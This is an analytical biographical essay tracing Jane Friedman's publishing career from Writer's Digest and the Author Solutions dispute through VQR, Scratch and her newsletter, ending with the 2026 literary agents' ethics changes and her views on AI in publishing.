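# Jane Friedman's career in publishing, from Writer's Digest to The Hot Sheet

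## Writer's Digest and F+W Media, 1997 to 2010

Jane Friedman is an American journalist and teacher who explains the book business to writers. She grew up in rural Indiana, lives in Cincinnati, and publishes The Bottom Line, a paid newsletter about publishing that she co-founded in 2015 as The Hot Sheet. Before that, she taught at two universities and ran digital publishing at a literary journal, the Virginia Quarterly Review. Her first long job was at F+W Media (called F&W Publications when she joined), the Cincinnati company that owned Writer's Digest magazine. She stayed for more than a decade and rose from book editor to publisher of the whole Writer's Digest business.

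She shares her name with a more famous publishing executive, who was president and chief executive of HarperCollins from 1997 to 2008 and then co-founded Open Road Integrated Media, which sells and markets ebooks. People mix them up. A month after the HarperCollins chief left in June 2008, the younger Friedman told the blog Publishing Careers that some of the farewell e-mails had come to her in Cincinnati, including one that called her "El Jefe".

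Writer's Digest has covered the craft and business of writing since 1920. By Friedman's time the magazine was one of many products, and F+W also sold instruction books under the same name, online courses, entry to writing competitions, and annual directories such as Writer's Market, which listed agents, publishers and magazines and their submission rules. The customers were aspiring writers, and their interests changed while she worked there. Friedman said in Mr. Media's *At Writer's Digest, Jane Friedman held every comma in place!*, a podcast interview from late 2009, that sales of books and articles on freelance journalism had fallen sharply over the decade, while material on writing a novel or finding an agent kept selling.

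A new novelist can publish in several ways, which differ mostly in who pays. In traditional publishing, the publisher bears the cost and risk of the book and pays the author. In self-publishing, the author bears the cost, keeps control, and sells directly to readers or through retailers such as Amazon. Paid publishing services charge authors to publish their books, usually by selling them a package, and critics call the worst of these companies vanity presses. In hybrid publishing, the author pays some or all of the costs, and the publisher selects, produces and distributes the books. Companies choose their own labels, which makes these models hard for outsiders to tell apart. Author Solutions, the paid publishing service central to Friedman's departure from F+W, called its business "indie publishing".

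### From intern to publisher

Friedman earned a bachelor of fine arts in creative writing at the University of Evansville, in Indiana. She told Publishing Careers that her career benefited greatly from the student newspaper and literary journal but little from the coursework. In spring 1996 a university board chose her, the only candidate, to edit the journal's 1997 edition. The journal had previously printed only work from the university. She and its adviser, Professor William Baer, renamed it the Evansville Review, advertised for outside submissions, and added poetry and fiction editors and a weekly meeting.

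Baer also knew someone at F+W, and through him Friedman got a summer internship there. A few months before graduating, she e-mailed the editorial director who had supervised her to ask for a job, and he said yes. She started in the book division, went part-time for a while to earn a master's in English at Xavier University, across the street from the office, and moved to the magazine before returning to books.

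One of her first assignments at the magazine was to cover self-publishing. Friedman (2025) recalls in *About The Bottom Line* that most people in the trade, including her colleagues, looked down on it. The novelist who interviewed her for the blog Wetmachine in 2010 first heard from her around June 2001, when she phoned to say his book had won its category in the magazine's self-publishing competition.

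By July 2008 she was editorial director, with responsibility for several imprints. Her area produced about 50 books a year: 15 to 20 from Writer's Digest Books, ten annual directories, 15 from the design imprint HOW Books, and a handful from smaller lines. She had seven editors, three designers and three data-entry assistants for the directories. Few people would move to Cincinnati for an F+W salary, so she hired young people with little or no publishing experience and trained them, which was more or less how she had started there. She said nobody at the company had held a job like hers five or ten years earlier.

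F+W made Friedman publisher of Writer's Digest in 2008, according to Wetmachine, probably in the second half of the year, since her title was still editorial director in July. As publisher, she also dealt with complaints. After Mike Sacks, one of her authors, complained on the Mr. Media podcast about how Writer's Digest had published his book, she wrote to the host, who expected a reprimand. Instead, she agreed with several of the criticisms and came on the show.

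Sources differ slightly on how long Friedman worked at F+W. She dates the start of her publishing career to 1997, and the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch announced her departure in mid-August 2010, about 13 years later. Wetmachine gave the length of her F+W career as 12 years. She may have been an intern in 1997 and started her staff job in 1998, which would explain the difference, but this is a guess.

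### One brand in place of separate units

Until late 2008, F+W ran the Writer's Digest magazine, books and other products as separate business units. The company then regrouped its products by audience, so that everything it sold to writers formed one "community" under one brand. Friedman described the first two weeks in a post on the magazine's site, *Two Weeks of WD's Brave New World*. She called it the most exciting time she had known there, though it was a bad year for the economy.

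The idea predated the reorganisation. That summer she had already described F+W as a company that published its content in different formats, with editors who often moved between magazines and books. Under the new structure, each title had a plan for doing this. Her main example was *Fire in Fiction*, literary agent Donald Maass's guide to writing novels, due in spring 2009. A year earlier, she wrote, F+W would have bought a couple of advertisements for it, perhaps placed an excerpt in the magazine, and done nothing more.

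Under the new plan, the campaign would start before the book reached shops. The website would post a preview chapter. The newsletters would offer a free chapter to download and, for readers who ordered in advance, access to an exclusive online chat with Maass. Full online courses and shorter webinars based on the book would run in the months before and after publication. The Kindle and other ebook editions would appear alongside the print edition, with a launch party on the site's blogs and forums. Maass would write a new article for the magazine that spring or summer and speak at at least one event in 2009.

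A reader buys a book on technique once, at a modest price, but may go on to pay for a course or a conference ticket based on the same material. The free chapter helps the publisher find that reader. Friedman told Wetmachine in 2010 that publishers in general were trying to collect readers' e-mail addresses so that they could sell to them directly. But the Maass campaign, as she described it, was a schedule drawn up two weeks into a new regime, and she gave no sales figures for it. Her account is good evidence of how the staff meant to work, but it doesn't show how much more they earned.

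She also wanted to digitise the older books so that writers could buy them by the chapter, and to put one editor in charge of all online content, whichever department had produced it. She planned to start live webinars by the end of 2008 and a new conference on the business side of being an author in autumn 2009. In *About Jane Friedman*, an older biography from about 2024, Friedman lists both among the things she launched at F+W and says they were still running.

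She also reports there that the brand brought in $10 million a year and that she oversaw a team of twenty covering editorial work, advertising, online education and e-commerce. Both figures come only from her. Flashes & Flames' *How e-commerce wrecked 106-year-old US specialist publisher* (2019) put the whole company's revenue at $90 million nine years after she left, so a brand of the size she describes would have been a substantial part of F+W, but not most of it.

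### Author Solutions and Abbott Press

Some of that revenue came from companies that Friedman later warned writers about. Throughout her years there, the magazine ran advertisements from paid publishing services, including some with a predatory reputation among writers. Friedman concedes this, but says the advertisements brought in so much money that refusing them was a "business impossibility" if the magazine was to stay profitable. She doesn't give figures. Advertising was one of the operations her team ran, so she was partly responsible for the compromise. She says the experience has made her especially hard on companies that seem more interested in taking writers' money than in helping them.

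In 2010 Author Solutions, the Bloomington, Indiana, company that owned AuthorHouse, iUniverse, Xlibris and several similar brands, proposed running a paid publishing imprint under the Writer's Digest name. Friedman writes that executives demanded the partnership in her final months and that she quit before it happened. In *The Book of Jane*, a 2021 Pipeline Artists profile, she had blamed "executive overreach" more broadly, giving the Author Solutions plan as one example, and felt it destroyed the brand.

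An earlier account comes from the novelist David Gaughran, who campaigns against Author Solutions. In *Writer's Digest Dumps Author Solutions*, Gaughran (2014) wrote that Friedman disliked both the idea and the general direction of the company, and resigned. He gives no source, and it may well have been Friedman herself, so his account is weak as independent confirmation. It does show that the explanation was circulating within four years of her leaving.

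In the older biography, Friedman instead writes that her leadership and business results at F+W landed her next job, teaching e-media at the University of Cincinnati, and she leaves out the dispute. I would not read much into that omission from a biography meant to win clients and speaking invitations. How she got the new job is a separate matter from why she wanted to leave the old one, and she had already talked about the dispute to Pipeline Artists.

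Friedman left There Are No Rules, the blog she had started for Writer's Digest on April 30, 2008, and invited its readers to her own site in *Goodbye to There Are No Rules*. But she kept some connection to Writer's Digest. When the podcast The Creative Penn interviewed her during her time at the university, its host introduced her as a contributing editor at Writer's Digest.

She did not object to self-publishing itself, but her advice on how to do it was close to the opposite of what F+W's new imprint would sell. In the Wetmachine interview, soon after she left, she advised a novelist with an excellent book to release it as an ebook first, spend any spare money on a professional cover and file conversion, and add a print-on-demand edition if readers asked for one.

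F+W announced the self-publishing imprint in January 2011, five months after Friedman left, and named it Abbott Press after Richard K. Abbott, a former Writer's Digest editor. New Jersey Stage's *Writer's Digest Partners with Author Solutions, Inc., to Launch Self-Publishing Division* (2011) preserves the press release, in which F+W's president, Sara Domville, argued that aspiring writers really want to be published, by one route or another, and that a company devoted to helping them should meet that desire. She promised that the imprint would have the same integrity and editorial standards as the rest of the brand. Publishers Weekly reported that Writer's Digest would oversee editorial direction and education, while Author Solutions handled sales, production and marketing. Writers who came because of the magazine would therefore deal with Author Solutions when paying for services.

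Packages cost from $999 to $8,299, with marketing services extra, according to Strauss (2011) in *Tidbits*, a column for Writer Beware, which warns authors about bad deals. Books in the two most expensive packages could receive an editorial review, which might lead to a Writer's Digest "Mark of Quality". This is hard to reconcile with Domville's promise, because a book could not be considered for the mark, however good it was, unless its author had bought one of those packages. Strauss also noted that Author Solutions already ran similar imprints for Harlequin, Thomas Nelson and others, and wondered whether expensive, print-centred packages had much of a future now that authors were rushing into ebooks.

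Phil Sexton, who succeeded Friedman as publisher, defended the deal in the comments under a critical blog post. In remarks that Gaughran later quoted, he acknowledged that it was "a scary line to be walking" but wrote that nobody there wanted to ruin a 90-year-old brand. His defence relied on trust in how the staff would handle things, but Author Solutions handled most of them.

Gaughran thought the partnership itself did the damage. By his account, only 5% of the people who enquired with Author Solutions became customers, so the company needed many enquiries, and a respected partner gave it both potential customers and credibility. If he is right, the audience that F+W had gathered under one brand in 2008 was a large part of what Author Solutions wanted from the deal.

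The partnership ended in the first half of 2014. F+W refused to comment, and the reason remains unknown. Gaughran's guesses included a change of heart and a calculation that the income wasn't worth the harm to the magazine's name. He declined to congratulate anyone, since Author Solutions brands were still buying advertisements in the magazine and booths at its conferences, as TeleRead also noted. So the dependence that Friedman describes continued after she had left and after the Writer's Digest connection with Abbott Press had ended.

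By August, Weinman's *Writer's Digest Tries Self-Publishing Again With BookBaby* (2014) was reporting a replacement, Blue Ash Publishing, with a different partner. Its packages cost from $417 to $3,137, and authors kept all the net sales income. Writer Beware's *Blue Ash Publishing* (2014) judged it a big improvement but objected to one of the review services in the packages. The post also argued that paid services have their place if they are transparent, reliable and reasonably priced, and don't hound their customers with sales calls.

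### The end of F+W

F+W filed for bankruptcy in March 2019 with debts of $105.2 million and $2.5 million in available cash, according to MediaPost's *F+W Media Files For Chapter 11 Amid Ecommerce Fiasco* (2019). It had already laid off 40 percent of its workers. Less than two years before the filing, its lenders had forgiven most of its debt in return for nearly all the shares, according to ABI's *Specialty Publisher F+W Media Files for Bankruptcy, Plans to Sell Business*.

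Management blamed the company's attempt to become an online retailer. As subscriptions and advertising fell, F+W had turned to selling goods to its hobbyist readers. Adweek's *This Publisher Thought Ecommerce Was Its Savior. Now It's Dead* traces the effort back about a decade and also cites the cost of the technology contracts F+W signed along the way. By that account, the effort would have begun in Friedman's time, and her team's duties included e-commerce. The decisive commitment came in 2014, when the chief executive, David Nussbaum, renamed the business "F+W, a Content + Ecommerce Company" and announced a move away from its roots in media.

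Selling online does not always ruin a magazine company. Flashes & Flames compared F+W with a British magazine publisher whose e-commerce revenue had more than doubled in 2018 and whose profits had also risen. *The Lessons of Media Bankruptcy (or, Sad Anniversary, F+W Media!)* (2020), an insider's essay, describes more ordinary management failures in F+W's last months: no approved budgets as March 2019 approached, unpaid contributors, and rumours of bankruptcy that executives never addressed.

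The sale that June split up what the 2008 reorganisation had joined. Penguin Random House bought the book business, including Writer's Digest Books and the directories, for $5.6 million in cash and $1.6 million in assumed liabilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Penguin Random House to Purchase Bankrupt F+W Media Assets* (2019). *F+W Communities Sell for $7.45 Million* (Cader, 2019) gives the price as $3 million in cash plus percentages. The magazine and the rest of the writing business went to a subsidiary of Active Interest Media, and Cader reports a price of $200,000 for Writer's Digest. Even without the books, and at a bankruptcy auction, that is startlingly low for a brand that had earned $10 million a year by its former publisher's count. On June 18, the day after Cader's report appeared, the magazine-trade newsletter Bo Sacks ran Friedman's article on the collapse, "An Insider's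 Perspective on the Fall of F+W Media".

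## University teaching, the Virginia Quarterly Review and Scratch, 2010 to 2014

Friedman next taught e-media (electronic media) full time at the University of Cincinnati's College-Conservatory of Music, starting in August 2010. In *On the subject of e-media and new opportunities* (2012), a write-up of a radio interview, she explained that e-media at a university covers radio, television, the internet and other electronic communication. Students earned a bachelor of fine arts and hoped for full-time careers in the media. A later job advertisement for the same division, Women's Audio Mission's *Assistant Professor, Audio/Sound Production, Univ. of Cincinnati* (2020), lists classes in film and television production, audio, multimedia and broadcast news, with courses on media writing, aesthetics and theory, for about 200 majors. Friedman taught writing, which she told The Creative Penn (2022)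 had been a "brief detour" from publishing.

Sources differ on her rank. Publishers Lunch called her a visiting professor, which normally means a temporary post. Soon afterwards, Wetmachine called her an assistant professor. That fits Friedman's description of the job as tenure-track, since American tenure-track professors usually start at that rank. She may have begun on a temporary contract that the university then converted, or Publishers Lunch may have been wrong.

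### A forecast about ebooks

In the same Wetmachine interview, Friedman predicted that ebooks would make up at least 30% of sales within five years. Pundits expected the Kindle, Amazon's e-reader, to cost $99 by Christmas, and she thought 30% was reasonable if the price fell further in 2011, even without dramatic new technology. She would have guessed 50%, but she thought too many people were attached to the feel and smell of paper and would take a while to get over it. She called her percentages arbitrary.

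Friedman's forecast looked about right for a while. By March 2012, according to notes on her interview with the podcast host Joanna Penn, ebooks had passed 20% at some publishers, and American growth was still huge. That growth then stopped, and in 2015 ebooks brought in roughly a fifth of US trade publishers' revenue, a share that was falling. The forecast was well off for traditional publishing. But Friedman hadn't said whether she meant copies or money, or whether she was counting self-published books, which are mostly ebooks and largely missing from publishers' figures. A count of copies that included them would come closer to her number.

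Friedman had treated the attachment to paper as nostalgia that would wear off. When she spoke to Penn, she saw a smaller future for print, with print on demand for self-published authors whose readers insisted on paper, and expensive, customised hardcovers for fans. In *Symposium* (2016), a set of short essays in the literary journal Boulevard, Kevin Larimer recalled that the rise of ebooks had once seemed to forecast the end of print. More than a decade later, he wrote, print was doing reasonably well. Larimer edited Poets & Writers Magazine, which sold both formats.

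She also published a free ebook during these years, *The Future of Publishing: Enigma Variations*. Someone had encouraged her to write about the future of publishing, but she had no interest, since nobody knew what it would be. She instead parodied other people's predictions and saved her honest opinion for the last chapter.

### The Virginia Quarterly Review

Friedman got her next job through Jon Parrish Peede, whom Adweek identified as publisher of the Virginia Quarterly Review (VQR). He had seen her work on a grants panel for the federal National Endowment for the Arts. On April 2, 2012, he announced in VQR's *Jane Friedman Joins VQR as Web Editor* that she would start in June. He wanted more online and digital content and a larger presence on social media. Friedman was an obvious choice because she had by then gained more than 150,000 Twitter followers by posting useful links a few times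 a day.

In *Are Literary Journals in Trouble?*, written after she had left VQR, Friedman says she gave up a tenure-track job to work there largely because of her fond memories of editing the Evansville Review. She had also admired VQR from a distance since its editor, Ted Genoways, made it into what she calls a cutting-edge, award-winning publication. But Genoways was leaving. UVA Today's *Recent Articles by Jon Peede* includes a headline from two days after Peede's announcement that congratulates Genoways on his editorship and names Donovan Webster as interim editor. In July, VQR still had not hired a permanent editor, and Friedman was telling writers that it might not be a good time to submit.

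VQR was founded in 1925 and is based at the University of Virginia. It was a non-profit, published mainly in print, and ran long journalism and photography from abroad alongside fiction, poetry and essays. The staff sometimes compared reading it to eating your vegetables. It already had a website and had released some digital versions, but the online side needed attention. Friedman's job was to revive the journal's social media, adapt the print edition for the web, commission online-only material, and build a community around the journal.

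The new site was up within nine months. *Scholarly Journal's Twittery New Look* (Woodroof, March 2013), a feature for local public radio, compared it to Wired magazine. By Friedman's account, she led the relaunch and a major migration of content to the new site, and started the journal's first digital subscription. When she left, 25% of subscriptions were digital, and visits to the website had doubled in the months when an issue came out.

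She gives no absolute numbers for either result, so it is hard to say how much VQR gained. If digital is 25% of the total, there is one digital subscriber for every three in print. The subscriber list could have grown by a third, if all the digital subscribers were new, or not at all, if they had all switched from print. The rise in visits is even harder to interpret, because she doesn't say what she was comparing the issue months with. If it was the same months before the relaunch, and every month used to bring the same number of visits, then doubling a quarterly's four issue months would add a third to the year's total, assuming the other eight stayed flat. That would be a good result for a literary journal, but much smaller than 100% suggests.

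She also taught at the university. GrubStreet's *Jane Friedman*, an instructor biography from the time, lists her subjects as digital publishing and online writing, and her homepage places the teaching in the Media Studies program. Her later biography says she was a professor at both universities. The homepage says only that she taught in Virginia in addition to editing at VQR, so the teaching was probably a side job.

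### More submitters than readers

Before Friedman joined VQR, its staff wrote in a January 2010 blog post, quoted by the Institute for the Future of the Book, that more than ten times as many people submitted work to the journal each year as subscribed to it. Friedman made this imbalance central to her criticism of literary journals, and she published most of that criticism after leaving VQR.

"The Future of the Gatekeepers", an essay in a University of Chicago Press anthology that Friedman announced in April 2015, presents her argument about journals most fully. She argues that a journal that reaches a few thousand people at best depends on prestige. Writers have to want to appear in it even though hardly anyone will read them there. That worked when there were few places to publish. Now most writers can find more readers by publishing their own work online, so editors have to be ever more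 exclusive to maintain what she calls a false scarcity. A journal's submission guidelines may get more visits than anything it publishes, but the editors offer those visitors only a request to subscribe. She thinks the writers come to hate the journal or ignore it.

A Facebook argument had convinced her that this was happening. Michael Nye of The Missouri Review had written a post encouraging writers to keep submitting after repeated rejections, and mentioned that the magazine had published several people who had been sending it work for more than a decade. Friedman found this heartening and shared it. Most commenters did not find it heartening, and some said they would rather self-publish. But more than 80 other people had liked the post, and commenters are often the people who are annoyed, so this is weak evidence about writers in general. She also concedes, against her own case, that poems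 and short stories can have little value outside the recognised literary world, which respects editorial selection and not self-publishing. A poet who wants that respect still needs the journals, even if many people read her blog.

In 2015 Friedman judged magazines for the Firecracker Awards, a literary publishing prize, and read the editors' letters in at least a dozen journals. Many of the editors said they looked for the best-quality writing. In her essay for the Boulevard symposium, she called this meaningless, because readers already have more good writing than they have time for. She recommended choosing a narrow group of readers and publishing work that matches their convictions, or finding a partner, such as a university or a company, that gains prestige from supporting literature.

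Larimer feared that publishers would try to reach more people by giving them less, in pieces short enough for someone who keeps checking a phone. He had no objection to new formats, and Friedman wasn't asking for shorter or easier work, so the two disagree less than they first appear to. But choosing work to suit readers' convictions does change what a journal publishes, so his warning also applies to that part of her advice.

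She repeated the argument around 2017, after consulting for several journals, and a board member of a small journal asked in the comments whether she was telling them to close. Friedman said she wasn't, and that a journal with enough support could carry on as it was if it didn't want more readers. This is a big concession, because it limits her criticism to journals that are short of money or readers, or that want to grow, and exempts those whose universities are happy to keep paying.

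### Scratch

In October 2013, while still at VQR, Friedman and the freelance writer Manjula Martin launched Scratch, a niche digital quarterly about writing and money. It grew out of Who Pays Writers?, a list Martin had started in 2012 where freelancers reported what publications paid them. People liked the list but kept asking for more context.

The first issue was free, and subscriptions were to cost $20 from January 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scratch magazine launches, lands Jonathan Franzen interview* (2013). The Billfold's *Women Launch Magazine Relevant To Our Interests* describes the founders' "Transparency Index", which showed what they had spent on hosting, design, contributors' pay and other things, and which personal relationships had led to which articles. Readers could learn, for instance, how such a small magazine had got a long interview with Franzen, whose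 spouse was a friend of Martin's family.

Martin ran the editorial side of Scratch, and Friedman did most of the technical and business work, including subscriptions. Both also wrote for it. Friedman's contributions included a piece on book contracts and another, with a downloadable spreadsheet, on how publishers calculate whether a book is worth publishing. 29th Street Publishing supplied the platform for a share of each sale, with no upfront fee.

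About 1,000 people paid $20 a year to read Scratch, which brought in around $20,000 a year before 29th Street took its share. Martin published about 40 stories a year, so spending all of that on writers would have paid them about $500 per story and left nothing for the editors. Sponsors brought in some more money during the last year. The magazine made a small profit in 2014, but Martin closed it in July 2015, having concluded that it did not earn enough to pay its editors, fund reported journalism or hire help. Martin later said that readers had been enthusiastic, but that reported journalism would have required charging them a lot more.

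By then Friedman had been gone for months. Martin told Laura Hazard Owen (2015), in *Scratch Magazine was profitable, but it's still shutting down*, that Friedman left in late 2014 to focus on her day job. That is plausible, since in May 2014 The Creative Penn introduced her as VQR's web editor, a teacher at the university and the editor of Scratch. It is not clear which job Martin meant. According to a later biography, Writer's Digest's *Jane Friedman*, she has freelanced full time since 2014, so she had either just left VQR or was about to, and the "day job" may have been her own business.

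The two founders also had different ideas about what Scratch could become, which may have mattered as much as the workload. Early in 2014 Friedman said that if the magazine became sustainable, it would probably be through additional content and services, not subscriptions. F+W had made its money from writers in a similar way. Martin saw that route too, and said Scratch could have become something like Writer's Digest or The Billfold, or something like the political magazine Jacobin. She wanted to combine practical advice with big ideas, and thought this was partly why the magazine earned so little.

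Martin thought the problem went beyond one magazine. In her view, journalism and creative writing mostly don't fit a profit model, and not everything should have to make money, as long as nobody is exploited, including the editor. In *The Internet sets writers free…to get new audiences* (Owen, 2017), she added that she was uncomfortable with moving the responsibility for paying from large institutions to individual readers. Friedman has long said that art and business need not be at odds, but she was no more hopeful than Martin about subscriptions. When someone at a 2017 writers' conference asked how a volunteer publication could start paying people, she said it couldn't unless readers were willing to pay or somebody gave it the money.

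They disagreed about what to do next. Martin wanted society to work out how to support writing that doesn't pay for itself, while Friedman expected the publisher to find a market or a patron. Scratch's subscription income supports what they agreed on, but the magazine can't settle their disagreement because it closed without testing the services Friedman had in mind.

Martin reused the name Scratch for an anthology of essays in 2017. Gazetteer SF's *A beloved magazine about writers and money is reborn as a newsletter* reports that she brought Scratch back in 2026 with three other writers, not including Friedman.

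## The Hot Sheet and The Bottom Line, 2015 to 2026

In 2015, soon after leaving Scratch, Friedman founded The Hot Sheet, another subscription publication for writers. Her co-founder, Porter Anderson, was a journalist who had worked for CNN and as an arts critic for the Village Voice. The Hot Sheet went out by e-mail every other Wednesday, to paying subscribers only.

They had met on Twitter. Friedman recalls that Anderson sent her tips for her weekly Writer's Digest column, "Best Tweets for Writers", and that they used to live-tweet conferences side by side. He then wrote a free column, Writing on the Ether, for her site, and together they programmed events with the conference Digital Book World and NINC, a novelists' organisation.

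Anderson explained the idea in *Introducing The Hot Sheet* (2017), a guest post for the ghostwriting agency Gotham Ghostwriters. The Hot Sheet was modeled on Wall Street analysts' advisory letters to clients and on the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch. The best publishers briefed their writers on the industry, he wrote, but freelancers had to keep up by themselves while meeting their deadlines. The slogan, "No drama. No hype.", was a dig at the blogs, forums and comment threads that were the main alternative. Subscribers could read one issue a fortnight and get back to writing. He and Friedman had designed it for authors, ghostwriters, freelance editors and designers, and he was pleased that other people in the industry were subscribing too.

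Friedman knew from Writer's Digest what writers would pay for, and many of them already followed her. Anderson knew the people who ran the industry, and Friedman says his skill at working a room made him invaluable. Around the time the newsletter started, he became editor-in-chief of Publishing Perspectives, the Frankfurt Book Fair's news site. That job complicates his claim that The Hot Sheet was "unattached to any publishing entity". The newsletter was independent, but one of its two editors worked for a trade fair whose customers it covered, so readers had to trust him to keep the two jobs separate.

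Friedman bought Anderson out in 2019. She doesn't give a price or a reason, but her affectionate tribute to him doesn't suggest a quarrel. He died in 2025 or 2026, after the newsletter had changed its name, and she learned of his death from Publishing Perspectives.

Digital Book World named Friedman its Publishing Commentator of the Year in 2019 and 2023, and the newsletter its Media Outlet of the Year in 2020. The awards show that people in the trade respected her work, though she had helped run events with the organisation.

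The newsletter was still fortnightly in December 2022, when Friedman discussed it with Penn (2022), and had become weekly by spring 2025. Friedman renamed it The Bottom Line in early 2025 to make it consistent with her other offerings on her website.

### Who makes it and what readers get

Friedman alone decides what the newsletter covers, and she pays freelance writers for articles. Nicole Klungle has copyedited and fact-checked it since 2015. Friedman's business partner, Mark Griffin, helps with production and customer support, and the cartoonist Bob Eckstein contributes to each issue.

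*Subscribe to Jane's publishing industry newsletter, The Bottom Line* lists three levels of subscription. Free subscribers get a weekly selection of industry news, previews of Friedman's longer analysis, and some full articles that non-subscribers can't open on the website. For $79 a year, readers get all her reporting, an archive of about 3,000 items going back to 2015, and her private resource guides. The $199 level adds public thanks and recordings of her recent classes. About half the subscribers work in the industry, and the other half are authors who treat writing as a profession. Friedman tells people hoping to get published that the newsletter probably won't help them do it.

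Companies can sponsor an issue, which Friedman labels clearly, but they can't buy coverage. She takes no retainers, and she discloses when she writes about a company that has hired her as a consultant. Her past clients include IngramSpark, which serves self-publishing authors, and the Authors Guild, which also offers its members discounts on her newsletter. She sets and applies these rules herself, a freedom she didn't have at Writer's Digest because the magazine needed the money from advertisers she distrusted.

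The rules can't prevent ordinary mistakes of judgement. In August 2022 the newsletter reported a claim from the trial over Penguin Random House's attempt to buy its rival Simon & Schuster. The claim was that half of the 58,000 trade titles published each year sell fewer than a dozen copies. It spread widely on social media, and some people refused to believe it. BookScan, which tracks book sales, then ran its own numbers and, as Friedman recalled to Penn, got about 25%. She was delighted, because a quarter is still a lot of books that hardly anyone buys. But the people who doubted the original figure were right to question it, since it was twice as high as BookScan's.

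### What it earns

Friedman puts the newsletter's revenue at roughly $150,000 a year. At $79 per subscription, that would be about 1,900 subscribers. Her older biography, from about 2024, lists more than 2,500, and she says the number has grown every year.

The two figures can both be right if many people pay less than $79. Dividing $150,000 by 2,500 gives $60 per subscriber, three times what Scratch charged, though the average is lower if the total includes sponsorship. Discounts through writers' organisations and group rates probably explain part of the gap, while readers on the $199 level raise the average. She published the revenue figure in April 2025, only months after the relaunch, so much of the money may have come from subscriptions sold under the old name, perhaps at a lower price.

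Friedman has to pay Klungle, Eckstein and the freelancers out of the $150,000, but her other costs are low. She told Penn that she would consider the newsletter platform Substack if she were starting today, because it helps new writers find readers, but that moving there now would mean giving up 10% of her proceeds. That would be $15,000 a year on her 2025 revenue. Writing for 2,000 people takes her no longer than writing for 200, so most of what a new subscriber pays is profit.

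In the same interview, she called The Hot Sheet "transactional", meaning that people paid for something useful on a schedule and would stop paying if she stopped delivering it. She said other newsletters depend on readers' goodwill towards the writer. She now asks for some of that goodwill too, since she sells the $199 level mainly as a way to support her mission.

### The agents' Canon of Ethics

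Literary agents sell authors' work to publishers and take a commission, usually 15%. Their main professional body in the United States is the Association of American Literary Agents (AALA), which has 765 members. Its Canon of Ethics limits the other ways members can make money from writers. In summer 2026 the AALA announced a looser version, which took effect on September 1.

Friedman had been following the subject for years. Her *AALA revises Canon of Ethics to allow for paid editorial services* covered an earlier change, which let agents charge for editing as long as the writer was not a client. An agent who later took on such a writer had to refund the editing fees. According to Strauss (2026), in *The AALA Makes Significant Updates to Its Canon of Ethics*, under the new rules the agent and writer instead agree on what happens to the money. Strauss asked how many eager writers with an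 offer of representation would object to an agreement not to be reimbursed.

Agents still may not charge reading fees or bill clients for editing. But they may now sell clients other services, such as marketing and web design, as long as representation doesn't depend on buying them. They may also accept an unsolicited reward for referring a client to another company if they disclose it and the client agrees. An agent may even become the client's publisher with a signed consent form.

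Jane Friedman's *Agent Business Models May Be Shifting*, published free to everyone on July 29, 2026, starts with the economics. By her count, at least twice as many new agents were announced each year from 2023 to 2025 as in 2022. Publishers Marketplace, an industry database, lists more than 3,000 agents and about 3,800 editors, although some of those agents have never reported a deal. She suggests that the number of agents has grown because anyone can call themselves an agent, more people do it as a side job, and some who worked for publishers have become agents as those companies merged.

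The association had also changed. Until 2022, members had to sell at least ten books in 18 months. Now anyone who works in author care at an agency can join, so more members probably don't make a living from commission. Friedman doesn't object to wider membership itself. Her worries, as Koehler summarises them in *The Shifting Landscape of Literary Agents*, are about referral fees, conflicts of interest, and subtle pressure on writers who have less power than their agents. She had left F+W over Abbott Press, another plan to sell services to aspiring writers under a name they trusted.

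Friedman then published a follow-up giving the association's view, as put by its president, Regina Brooks. Only paying subscribers could read it, which was awkward because Friedman's criticism was free to read and this was the fullest reply in her newsletter. Brooks also made part of the case to Publishers Weekly. Inside Agenting's *LOOSE CANON* quotes her as saying that authors now have to do "the lion's share of the work" and were asking their agents how to do it, so agents needed a way to charge for the help. The association also argued that publishers had merged, new ways to publish had appeared, and clients increasingly wanted help with them.

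Richard Curtis, the agent who writes Inside Agenting, is sympathetic to the new rules. He once led the association's predecessor and resigned because its ethics committee was uneasy about the ebook company he ran alongside his agency. But he also points out the temptation for agents to act as publishers. If a foreign publisher buys rights for $10,000, an agent on 15% takes $1,500, while an agent who is also the publisher might claim half, or $5,000. Holloway's *US Agents Change Their Guidelines to Reflect New Ways of Working* was more positive still, treating the rules as overdue recognition of independent authors by the agents' association. He was writing for the Alliance of Independent Authors, one of the groups that offer discounts on Friedman's newsletter, so her business partners don't all share her view.

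By October 2, Dystel, Goderich & Bourret, a major agency, had resigned from the association, as Bransford (2026) reported in *Major agency resigns from AALA over ethics changes (This week in books)*. In its *AALA Statement*, the agency objected above all to agents keeping editing fees from writers they later represent, and referred readers to Friedman's article for the details. Friedman shouldn't be credited with the resignation, because the agency had written to the ethics committee when the changes were announced, and resigned after the committee heard its objections but refused to change anything.

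In November Friedman interviewed Michael Bourret, one of the agency's partners, on YouTube, and then published a guest article by a former agent, *A Former Agent Discusses Why She Left Agenting Before Charging Writers* (Kole, 2026). Friedman had asked whether selling services would make agents seem less mythic to aspiring writers. Kole expects the reverse, because an agent's prestige makes the editing easier to sell. Writers came to her own editing business because of her years at a well-known agency. Kole competes with agents who edit, so she has an interest in the outcome, but her argument is convincing, because a writer choosing between two equally skilled editors has good reason to pick the one who might also represent the book.

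### Artificial intelligence

In the 2022 interview, Friedman told Penn that AI did not threaten writers, because readers still cared about the person behind a story. She also wondered how courts would rule if someone fed a famous author's books into an AI and used it to generate new ones. In August 2023 she found books she had not written on sale under her name. Whoever was behind them could rely on buyers recognising her name, without needing AI that could write as well as she does.

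Friedman wrote on her blog that she would rather see her books pirated than have fake ones sold under her name. Reporters soon wanted to talk to her about the fakes, and by March 2024 she had appeared in stories on AI-generated books in Wired and the Washington Post and on NPR. By autumn 2026 she was taking one or two media calls a week about AI and publishing.

In much of her recent work on AI, Friedman tries to calm writers down. In *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, Friedman (2026) says the panic online bears little resemblance to what agencies and publishers are doing. Every major publisher uses AI somewhere in its business, and she thinks most professionals use it to save time, often in closed systems that don't train on authors' work. She advises writers to read an agent's or publisher's AI policy, or ask for one, but admits they can't stop someone from quietly pasting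 a manuscript into a chatbot. She worries more about the people authors hire themselves, such as a publicist who sells an AI-generated campaign plan or an editor who passes off AI feedback as their own.

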